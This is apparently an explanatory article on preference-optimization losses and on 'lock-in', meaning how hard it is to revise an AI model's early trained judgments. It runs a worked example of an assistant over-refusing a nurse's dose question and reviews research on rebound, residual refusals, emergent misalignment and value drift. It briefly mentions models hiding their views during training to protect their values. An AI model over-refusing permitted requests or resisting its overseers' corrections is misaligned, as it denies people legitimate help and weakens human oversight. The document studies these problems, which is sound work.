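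Recent work has begun to question the assumption that every pair has a correct winner. *PLC-DPO* (2026) observes that most robust losses smooth, filter or reweight pairs but keep the recorded winner. These losses therefore don't directly handle a pair whose label should be reversed or one that should have no winner. The nurse's request could be either, depending on the overseer's eventual views. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also keeps the recorded winner, but learns a weight for each example instead of assuming one noise rate. A low weight would slow training on the nurse's pair, but a one-sided pair with nothing to oppose it has no finite optimum even at a small weight, so slowing the training may not be enough in a long run.

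### Giving the push a limit

The method that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, *identity preference optimization* or IPO, changes what counts as reward. Classic RLHF in effect rewards the log odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. IPO rewards the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. For a single labelled pair, the loss is

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

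Training moves the log odds towards $1/(2\beta)$ and penalizes the model for going further, so β still constrains the model even when all the labels agree. With a soft label $p$, the target becomes $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$.

These numbers follow if each response is compared with one drawn at random from the base model. Half the time, the refusal is compared with another refusal, which counts as a 50% chance of winning. The other half, it is compared with the answer and wins with probability 0.6. The refusal therefore wins 55% of the time overall, and the answer wins 45%. Dividing the difference of 0.1 by β gives the target log odds. With β = 0.1, the log odds are 1, and the assistant refuses 73% of the time.

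That is much closer to the raters' split than 98.3%, but β isn't comparable between the two methods because their rewards are on different scales. IPO also doesn't generally match the raters' split. A developer could choose β ≈ 0.25 so that a 60 to 40 split gives a 60% refusal rate, but a 90 to 10 split would then give about 83%.

In the three-action test, IPO stayed close to its reference when the penalty was strong, while DPO did not. In the film-review test by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, IPO averaged 0.82, slightly below label smoothing, though the warning about decisiveness applies here too. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) identifies a gap in the guarantee: IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of responses that raters compared, but does not constrain other responses. The assistant could keep the right ratio of refusals to doses while moving most of its probability to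 a third kind of response that raters never compared, so its KL divergence from the reference can still be unbounded.

Another proposal scales the push to the strength of the preference. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(2p-1)m\big)$. For a pair with no preference, $2p-1$ is zero and the pair doesn't change the model, whereas smoothing pulls an evenly split pair back towards the reference model's odds if other training has moved them. In the nurse's case the factor is 0.2, so training starts with a fifth of the push a unanimous label would give. But the loss still has no minimum, and with enough steps the assistant would always refuse.

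In experiments with labels from another language model, geometric averaging produced better-liked responses than smoothing, especially when most preferences were only moderately strong. The paper criticises smoothing for reproducing the distribution of preferences too faithfully, and demonstrates this with a made-up problem in which the training data were concentrated around a poor option. The criticism is fair if the goal is to find the best response, but an overseer who wants to preserve disagreement may consider the same behaviour an advantage.

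The table below gives the refusal rate that each loss drives the model toward in the nurse example, calculated from the formulas above. An entry of 100% means the loss has no finite stopping point.

| Loss | Majority label only, β = 0.1 | All 100 votes, β = 1 | All 100 votes, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 100% | 60% | 98.3% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | over 99.99% | 58% | 96.2% |
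| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 100% | 62.5% | 99.4% |
| IPO | 99.3% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| Geometric averaging | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When β is small, keeping the votes matters less than one might expect. Every loss in the last column except IPO gives a refusal rate above 96%.

### Training against several reward models

A developer may also doubt the reward model. The RLHF Book reproduces an experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized an assistant against one and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. The remedies the book lists include ensembles, which are several reward models used together.

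A cautious way to use them is to maximize the worst case, as *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes for a family of reward models that all fit the data reasonably well. With $S$ as that family, the idea can be written as

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in S}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The assistant moves away from the reference only as far as the least favourable reward model supports.

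With 100 votes, a 95% confidence interval for the share of raters who prefer refusing runs from about 50.4% to 69.6%. If $S$ contains a reward model for every value in that range, the least favourable one has a reward gap of only 0.016. At β = 0.1, the assistant would refuse 54% of the time, so its behaviour would barely differ from the base model's. This looks like a good way to treat a tentative verdict.

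But suppose the developer collects 10,000 votes and they also split 60 to 40. The interval narrows to between 59% and 61%, and the assistant refuses about 97.5% of the time. The reward models now give similar estimates of what the raters prefer, although the raters are as divided as before. An ensemble protects against having too little data about the raters. It represents the overseer's own doubt only if the developer adds it by hand, for example by including a reward model that scores answering higher, because the overseer thinks she may come to that view. Any move away from the base model would then score worse under one of the two reward models, and the assistant would stay at 50%.

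### Matching the raters on purpose

Xiao and colleagues designed an objective whose optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences. They replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The solution is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$, which doesn't depend on the reference model or β. For the nurse, the odds of refusing are 1.5 to 1, so the assistant refuses 60% of the time, however often the base model did. The paper shows that other common penalties on distance from the reference don't produce this solution, and that stopping training early only reduces the distortion, because the training target is wrong.

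In practice, the pure version produced gibberish because it had no reference model to favour real answers over nonsense. For OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, where lower usually means more natural) rose to over 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept a comparison with the reference for the rest.

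They measured success by how far the assistant's relative probabilities for two responses were from the reward model's predicted preferences, with zero being a perfect match. With β = 1, the modified method reduced this distance from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, or by about 29% and 41%, but both models were still far from a match. Because the comparison is with the reward model, copying its errors about the raters also counts as success.

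The odds of refusal also depend on how many ways each response can be worded. If there are three natural ways to word the refusal and one to give the dose, and each refusal has the same reward advantage of 0.405, the formula gives total odds of 4.5 to 1 in favour of refusing. The assistant would then refuse 82% of the time because there are more ways to word a refusal, even though the raters' views haven't changed.

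### What should the undecided developer ask for?

Proportional behaviour is useful when the assistant's job is to represent a population. In Xiao and colleagues' example, a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Soft labels can produce proportional behaviour if β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, or if the developer uses a method designed to match preferences.

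Refusing the nurse's question at random 60% of the time would be a strange policy. The assistant would treat two identical nurses differently in 48% of cases. It would also give little protection against a liar, who could ask five times and have a 92% chance of learning the dose. Each nurse would receive either a firm refusal or a plain answer, with no sign that the developer was unsure.

A developer may instead want the assistant to act consistently while saying that the question is open. Soft labels on two firm responses can't teach this, because the assistant doesn't say so in either one. The developer needs to write a third response, in which the assistant might give the range printed on the leaflet, explain that it can't check who is asking, and acknowledge that people disagree about how much more it should say. Even if the overseer is torn between refusing and answering, she may be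 fairly sure she prefers this response to both.

If 80 of 100 raters preferred the hedged response to each of the firm ones, training with β = 0.1 would make the assistant give it practically every time. This amplification would help, since the assistant would consistently express a judgment the overseer actually holds. A small β does harm when the available responses express more confidence than the overseer has. The hedged style could still spread to questions she has settled, as refusals spread to questions about Linux processes.

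Perhaps the developer mainly wants a model that is easy to change if the overseer changes her mind. Soft labels help a little, because they keep the odds finite. At odds of 58 to 1 against giving the dose, the assistant still gives it about once in 59 attempts, so a method that trains on the assistant's own answers will occasionally have an answer that gives the dose and can be rewarded.

But a soft label determines the model's behaviour after this round of training, and how hard that behaviour is to revise depends on choices made in the next round. Suppose a year later the raters split 60 to 40 in favour of answering, and the developer trains on an exact soft label with last year's assistant as the reference. The new reward gap cancels the old one, and the assistant refuses 50% of the time, whether β was 1 or 0.1 in both years. With the base model as the reference, it would have refused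 40% of the time with β = 1 and 1.7% with β = 0.1. The first year's verdict therefore held back the second, even though the labels recorded the raters' doubt exactly in both years.

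## What counts as lock-in, and how to test for it

Suppose the overseer now wants the assistant to give the nurse her dose 60% of the time. Write $C(M)$ for the number of training steps, or of comparisons, needed to bring a model $M$ to that behaviour. Lock-in is the difference

$$L = C(\text{trained model}) - C(\text{base model}).$$

If $L$ is positive, the first year's training made the second verdict harder to learn. $L$ can also be negative, because the first round may have taught the model something useful, such as how to recognize a question about doses, that could make the second verdict easier to learn.

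A base model would need extra training just to learn to follow instructions, so a fair test gives both models the same general training and varies only the early verdict. The result also depends on the training method. With last year's assistant as the reference model and an exact soft label, the second year's training levelled off at a refusal rate of 50%, and no number of extra steps with that method would have brought it down to 40%.

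Some lock-in comes simply from having further to go. Let $z$ be the log odds of giving the dose and $p$ the matching probability, and suppose the developer trains without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning on the dose answer raises $z$ at a rate proportional to $1-p$. Reinforcement learning that rewards the answer raises it at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, because a model that rarely gives the dose rarely earns the reward. The time needed to move from $z_0$ to $z_1$ is then

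$$T_{\text{SFT}} = (z_1 - z_0) + (e^{z_1} - e^{z_0}), \qquad T_{\text{RL}} = 2(z_1 - z_0) + 2\sinh z_1 - 2\sinh z_0.$$

The table gives the time to reach 60% answers, in arbitrary units that aren't comparable between the two columns.

| Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, refuses 50% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| First year with β = 1, refuses 60% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
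| First year with β = 0.1, refuses 98.3% | 5.9 | 67.4 |

After a first year with β = 0.1, the revision takes about 7 times as long as it would from the base model if it uses supervised fine-tuning, and 41 times as long if it uses reinforcement learning. These ratios are only illustrative, because a real network has more than one adjustable number. But a developer could anticipate this kind of lock-in from the refusal rate. It is harder to tell whether two models that refuse equally often would take equally long to revise.

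### Persistence, forgetting and protected values

The assistant may go on refusing nurses for years because nobody trains it to do anything else. Developers usually want this persistence, but it doesn't show how hard the behaviour would be to change. A behaviour that has lasted for years could still disappear after an afternoon of training.

Forgetting occurs when training on something new makes a model lose something it learned earlier. If the model forgets last year's verdict, revising that verdict becomes easier. But training on the new verdict may also make the model forget other things, such as how to refuse a request for a poison, and the developer should count the repairs as part of the effort of revision. Lock-in can arise from the ordinary mechanics of changing weights, even if the model does nothing to protect its values, such as hiding its views during training.

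The other possibility is *plasticity loss*, where the network becomes worse at learning anything new. To check, the developer can teach both models something unrelated to medicine. If last year's assistant is slow to learn that too, the problem is plasticity loss, but if it is slow only on the nurse's request, the problem is lock-in.

### Networks that become worse at learning

Researchers noticed more than two decades ago that training can leave a neural network less able to learn. More recently, Ash and Adams (2020) studied *warm-starting*, which means continuing to train an existing network when new data arrive instead of starting again from random weights. A warm-started network can end up less accurate on unseen examples than one trained from scratch on all the data. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) described a *primacy bias* in reinforcement learning, in which an agent overfits to its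 earliest experience and then learns less from later experience. Both effects resemble lock-in, but they concern how well a network learns in general and can occur even when the new data don't contradict the old.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained the models on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens of each language before moving to the next. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its prediction loss fell.

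The larger models at first became better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5% for the largest. Eventually all of them became worse. The 5-million and 12-million-parameter models declined from the first cycle onwards, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a power law to the point where the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}.$$

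Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ counts blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. These are long extrapolations from small models, and the fit has outliers even within the range tested. Models of up to 27 million parameters also declined when trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so sudden switches between languages can't be the whole cause. Some models had inactive units, poorly used attention heads and growing weights, but none of these consistently tracked the decline.

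A round of feedback is tiny by comparison, so these results give little reason to expect one year's verdicts to greatly weaken a large model's ability to learn. Pretraining might do so before feedback begins. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in pretraining. After fine-tuning on the same instruction data, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found no such effect in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

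Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count this as plasticity loss, but the mechanism seems closer to forgetting. Springer and colleagues found that adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trace part of the effect to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining. They find that this makes models more prone to forgetting in supervised fine-tuning.

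Plasticity lost in pretraining increases the amount of training needed to teach a revised judgment, whether that training starts from the base model or the trained one. Lock-in is measured as the difference between the two amounts, so most of this effect cancels out. Developers may be able to restore lost plasticity by moving the weights back towards the base model's or by resetting them fully, but a network that learns everything else easily could still be locked in to its early judgment on the nurse's request.

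### Three measurements

A direct test of lock-in measures how much training it takes to revise an early verdict. The developer trains last year's assistant and a control on the new verdict and counts the steps each needs to reach the chosen refusal rate on requests held out from training. The control has had the same general training but none on the early verdict. The held-out requests should include some from carers and pharmacy students, since the first verdict may have spread to them. The developer should also run the experiment in the opposite order, training the model to answer first and refuse second, because refusals may be easier to learn than answers.

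The *residue after revision* is any difference that remains between the revised assistant and the control when both behave alike. For example, the developer can compare the probabilities the two models assign to the exact refusals that raters preferred last year, or test how quickly each model learns to refuse again.

To measure *relapse under unrelated training*, the developer trains both assistants in the same matched pair on a subject other than drugs, such as arithmetic. If the revised assistant drifts back to refusing and the control doesn't, the old verdict still has an effect. This matters because developers keep training assistants for other purposes after settling a question like the nurse's.

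The measurements can conflict. An assistant might be easy to revise and still revert at the next opportunity, and research on fine-tuning suggests this is realistic.

### Why alignment training can look both fragile and sticky

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, which seems to make lock-in unlikely. If a few hundred examples can remove a behaviour that took thousands to instil, the overseer should be able to reverse an earlier judgment easily with further training.

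*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this fragility to *elasticity*, which combines *resistance* and *rebound*. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of text. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly towards that distribution when later training works against the alignment.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it fits large datasets at the expense of small ones. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one:

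$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(i).$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and the second factor is the change in the KL divergence between the model's distribution and that dataset's. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the disturbance increases the model's divergence from the alignment data by about 10,000 times as much as its divergence from the pretraining data.

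The theorem assumes that the datasets have a particular statistical shape and that the model fits all of them jointly, so the order of training plays no part in it. Two rounds of feedback of equal size would resist change equally, whichever came first. The theorem can therefore explain why pretraining outweighs feedback, but not why early feedback would outweigh later feedback.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on text written by later ones, and vice versa. Training loss was lower for later versions trained on earlier versions' text in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from clear (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions also used different texts, so some of the gap may exist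 because the earlier versions wrote text that was easier to predict.

The rebound experiment is closer to the overseer's problem. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, or on safe answers to risky questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster under a small amount of negative training and then declined more slowly. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (tested from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining.

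If elasticity alone explained lock-in, lock-in would depend on the base model's behaviour. Moving the assistant from 98.3% refusals back towards the base model's 50% should be easy. Getting from there to a firm habit of answering would be as hard as it had been to instil the refusal. Training on the first year's judgment would add some retraining, most of it easy, and would have no further effect once the model had returned to the base model's rate.

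### The two forces in fine-tuning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that something does stay behind. Their theory starts with an *alignment score*, the probability that a model gives an answer of the desired kind, and they derive how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and training on one token doesn't directly affect the scores of others. Let $s$ be the probability of refusing, $a_i$ the share of refusals that use wording $i$, $b_i$ the same share among the other answers, and $p_i$ the share of wording $i$ in the training data. With learning rate $\eta$, the change in $s$ is approximately

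$$\Delta s = \eta\, s(1-s)\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i p_i (a_i - b_i)}_{\text{driving force}} \; \underbrace{-\, s \textstyle\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s) \sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

The *driving force* is positive when the training examples resemble the model's own refusals more than its other answers. The *rebound force* depends only on the model's current output. It usually lowers the refusal rate when the model refuses most of the time and raises the rate when the model rarely refuses.

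The rebound is weaker when the assistant words its refusals in more varied ways. Suppose the assistant refuses 90% of the time and has ten equally likely ways to give the dose. If it always refuses in the same words, the sum of squares for refusals is 1 and the rebound force is −0.89. With ten equally likely refusals, the sum is 0.1 and the force falls to −0.08.

This formula has no term for the base model, although the name suggests a pull towards it. One force is the part of an ordinary supervised fine-tuning step that raises the probabilities of the training examples, and the other is the part that lowers the probabilities of whatever the model currently produces. The formula for longer answers is more complicated and assumes that the way training on one text affects another stays roughly constant. The researchers couldn't measure the forces directly in large models, so their experiments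 test only whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base after some light instruction training, with three runs per experiment. In the first stage, each model learned a behaviour from 8,192 examples, such as giving safe answers to risky questions. In the second, it trained on the opposite behaviour. The models quickly returned to their starting scores, however long the first stage had lasted. The same happened when models trained on bad advice first and good advice second. The base model needed no training to reach the starting score, so by the definition of lock-in these models had some, but not much.

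To test whether the variety of refusals matters, the researchers taught Llama and Gemma to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary refusals written by Qwen3-8B, or those same refusals rewritten in ten styles. In the second stage, the models trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster, even when they started at the same safety rate. This also happened when the second stage used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. The result fits the theory, but variety may not be the only cause, because Qwen's refusals probably also taught the models more about why a request was harmful than a stock sentence could.

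### A dropped view that returns faster

In a third stage, Huang and colleagues trained the models on the original behaviour again. To start every model with the same behaviour, they picked the step in the second stage where its score had returned to baseline. They allowed a tolerance of half a percentage point for safety and sentiment, and three points for misalignment, which had only 44 test prompts. The longer a model had first trained on the behaviour, the faster it relearned it. This held for safe answers, bad advice, positive reviews and negative reviews. The researchers call this pattern the *rehearsal priming effect*.

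They also looked for the residue directly. At the matched points, they measured the average log-probability per token that Gemma-2-2B gave to the first-stage examples. The table shows averages over their three runs.

| First-stage steps | 0 (base model) | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
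| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Bad advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

The model went through 1,024 steps of safety training, then a reversal that removed the training's effect on its safety score. Afterward, it still gave each token of the old safe answers about 1.4 times the probability that the base model did, which compounds to a factor of about 20 million over a 50-token answer. Any particular 50-token answer is still extremely unlikely, so a test that samples 1,000 answers and counts the safe ones could easily miss the difference.

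Two models can refuse equally often but differ in which refusals they are likely to give. Returning a model's refusal rate to its earlier level doesn't necessarily undo changes in how it refuses. If the developer later trains the model on refusals like those used in earlier training, they will resemble the refusals it already tends to give, so the new training will push it harder toward refusing than it would push a model without that earlier training.

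The base model is an imperfect reference for the residue because it went through neither stage. Some of the gap may reflect general familiarity with film reviews or risky questions, and a model trained only on the second stage would have been a better control. The increase from 128 to 1,024 steps is stronger evidence, since all those models went through both stages. However, the models with a longer first stage may also have needed a longer reversal, and the trend for bad advice is noisy. The third stage used the same kind of examples as the first, so faster relearning may partly reflect familiar wording. A developer could test this by writing new refusals that express the old verdict in different words.

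Even so, this is good evidence that a view the overseer has dropped can disappear from behaviour through elasticity but leave a residue that makes it return faster. In the nurse example, the revised assistant could pass every test in the second year. If a later dataset on medical caution included a few hundred old-style refusals, the assistant might start refusing nurses again sooner than a model that never had the first year's training. The developer would notice only by testing again after adding the data.

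Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning in these experiments and leave preference optimization to future work, so the results may not carry over to DPO or RLHF. In those methods, the KL penalty pulls the model towards a reference model, and their rebound force doesn't include that pull.

### Matched models that diverge

Models that look the same can also respond differently to the same preference training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B model that had been pretrained on about 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on a further 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics, or harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe replies. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

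After this stage, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then applied DPO with 60,000 preference pairs that didn't target safety. The web-text copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points, and the safety-text copy's fell by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, to about 59% accuracy. In Pythia-1B, a model from another family, DPO lowered the rates by 25.3 and 10.5 points, but the copies were less well matched at the start.

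This experiment is close to the relapse test, and it shows that two models with matching scores on standard benchmarks can respond differently to further training. But the copies differed in their last pretraining text, and none had received early feedback that the overseer later revised. The experiment therefore measured how much of the latest lesson survived and didn't test whether an older, rejected one would come back.

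The order of the texts also gives little support to the idea that what a model learns first persists, because the more recent text had the larger influence. When the researchers used both safety text and filtered web text, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points on one set of unsafe prompts, and the copy trained on it first lost 50.7.

The effect was small in a model that had already been trained on a lot of text. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the safety text's advantage fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with wide variation between runs. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5. A year of feedback is also a small share of a modern assistant's total training. But feedback comes later than pretraining text and targets behaviour more directly, so its share of tokens may understate its influence.

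### Repeated reversals

If early training makes later revision harder, the effect should appear when a model is trained back and forth between two behaviours. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An Emergent Mirage* with *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already had assistant training, and 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. One training sequence went from risky answers to safe ones and back to risky, and the other went from safe to risky and back to safe. They trained only small added matrices (LoRA) and left the original weights fixed.

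The researchers measured misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and having another language model grade them. In the first results, training on risky advice made the model misaligned, about 40 safe examples reversed this, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. This looked like a strong case of lock-in, in which the safe training had made the model resistant to risky advice.

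But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened the safe answers to match, the resistance and the near-instant recovery both largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggested. They tested only one base model, but the result still shows that a difference in length can produce something that looks like lock-in.

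The same problem could affect the safety results of Huang and colleagues, because another model wrote the safe answers while the unsafe ones came from an existing dataset. It is less likely to explain their sentiment results, because the positive and negative texts were both film reviews from the same website. In the nurse example, a refusal may take one sentence while a useful answer about a dose takes several. A developer who compares how hard it is to switch in each direction should first match the lengths of the answers. Otherwise, the developer may mistake the effect of longer answers for the effect of last year's verdict.

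## Whether the first stage of training fixes a model's values

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before preference optimization, so an overseer's earliest judgments tend to reach the model as example answers and her later corrections as comparisons between answers. If the first stage fixed the model's values, her corrections would have little effect, however clear they were.

In *Value Drifts* (2025, revised 2026), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked four base models through both stages of training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy the same questions about contested topics. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values and that preference optimization rarely changes them, but their tables support a weaker claim.

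### Measuring a stance

The questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. The researchers reworded the prompts as questions, grouped them by subject and picked 11 topics on which people's values differ, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They removed the purely factual questions and kept 50 per topic, or 550 in total.

Each saved copy answered every question five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers used the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the three labels, so an ambiguous answer could count as partly neutral and partly supportive. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for about 93% of 25,000 answers.

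Write $v_t(s)$ for the average probability of stance $s$ on one topic after $t$ training steps. The *drift magnitude* over a stage of training is the change from its start to its end:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(s) - v_{\text{start}}(s).$$

A magnitude of 0.38 for "neutral" means the neutral share rose by 38 percentage points. The *drift time* is the fraction of the stage's steps that the model needed to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value for that stance. A drift time of 0.09 means the change was essentially complete after 9% of those steps.

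A stance is a crude measure of a value because, as Bhatia and colleagues point out, an answer opposing immigration on economic grounds counts the same as one opposing it on cultural grounds. The labels are also hard to interpret for some topics. Training Llama-3-3B on an ordinary instruction dataset raised its "support" for the topic "racism" by 0.13, but GPT-4o was probably counting answers that took racism seriously as a problem as support. The figures for abortion or immigration are easier to trust because people take recognizable sides on those topics.

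### What the first examples set

The researchers fine-tuned each base model on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and the researchers trained on about 256,000 English examples from it. Alpaca contains about 47,000 training examples, mostly answers to everyday tasks, written by an older OpenAI model. On the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's answers were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

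The models moved towards whichever dataset they were trained on. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, and raised the neutral share for the other three models by 0.31 to 0.36. On abortion, it raised Llama-3-3B's neutral share by 0.73. Alpaca barely changed Llama-3-3B's neutral share on immigration (0.01) but raised its support by 0.15. Alpaca's effect was less consistent across models, since support for immigration rose by only 0.01 in Qwen-3-4B.

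The jump may have come earlier than the drift time of 0.09 suggests. The researchers saved WildChat models every 500 steps, and 0.09 is the lowest drift time in their tables for this stage, so it probably marks the first copy they tested. That copy had trained on about 64,000 conversations.

It is also unclear how much of this counts as a value. WildChat's answers come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and the models picked up its wording. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B answered a question about teaching children about gender identities with an enthusiastic yes. After fine-tuning on WildChat, it first said that as an AI language model it had no personal opinions, then recommended such teaching anyway. A model can learn a stock opening like this very quickly, and the opening may be enough to move an answer towards "neutral". In the nurse example, an assistant could learn in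 its first hours of training to start every medical answer with a disclaimer without learning much about when to give a dose.

### Later training on ordinary comparisons

For the second stage, the researchers trained the fine-tuned models further on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with about 61,000 pairs of answers. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the reinforcement learning algorithm in the classic version of RLHF. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and aims to raise the preferred answer's score above the other's by a set margin.

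Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal to none, and report similar results with HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table below shows how much Llama-3-3B's neutral share changed during fine-tuning on WildChat and during later training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | Fine-tuning on WildChat | Then PPO | Or DPO | Or SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
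| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" is a reasonable description of the change on abortion, where at least four fifths of the new neutrality remained after every method. It doesn't fit the results on climate change, where PPO removed about 70% of the neutrality that fine-tuning had added and SimPO removed nearly all of it. Support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, so both models ended up more supportive than the base model. The paper's text also describes DPO as causing slightly more change than the other two methods, but SimPO caused the most on immigration and climate change. With only 50 questions per topic, changes of a few hundredths could be noise, but a change of 0.27 probably isn't.

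### Pairs that agree on the disputed point

The researchers attribute the small changes to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets taking nearly the same stance. They call the difference in stance the *value gap*. The pairs they examined often differed only in style or tone.

This happens because the methods learn from differences between paired answers. If both answers defend immigration and raters prefer the clearer one, training rewards clarity but not the stance, which both answers share. A reward model fitted to the same pairs can't learn from them that one stance is better.

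In the nurse example, suppose the developer fine-tuned the assistant on refusals in the first year and collected 60,000 comparisons in the second. If only 50 of them compared a refusal with an answer that gave the dose, and the rest compared two refusals or were unrelated to medicine, the assistant might refuse nurses as often as before. The developer would learn almost nothing from this about how firmly the first year's examples had fixed the behaviour, because the second year's training did little to discourage it.

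A small value gap doesn't explain the climate results. UltraFeedback's ratings covered helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and whether an answer followed instructions. Raters may have marked down answers that dodged the question. Training on these ratings would then have made the models less evasive, so they again expressed the stance they had been avoiding. In that case, the comparisons could have changed the stance even if no pair contained opposing views on the climate.

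### Pairs that disagree on purpose

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They collected 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a given position and one opposing it. In one condition they always labeled the supporting answer as preferred, and in the other they swapped the labels, so both conditions used the same texts.

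They found that PPO left the models' stances roughly as they were after fine-tuning, which they attribute to the KL penalty. DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already tended to take, but moved the model only partway towards one it rarely took. SimPO caused modest changes.

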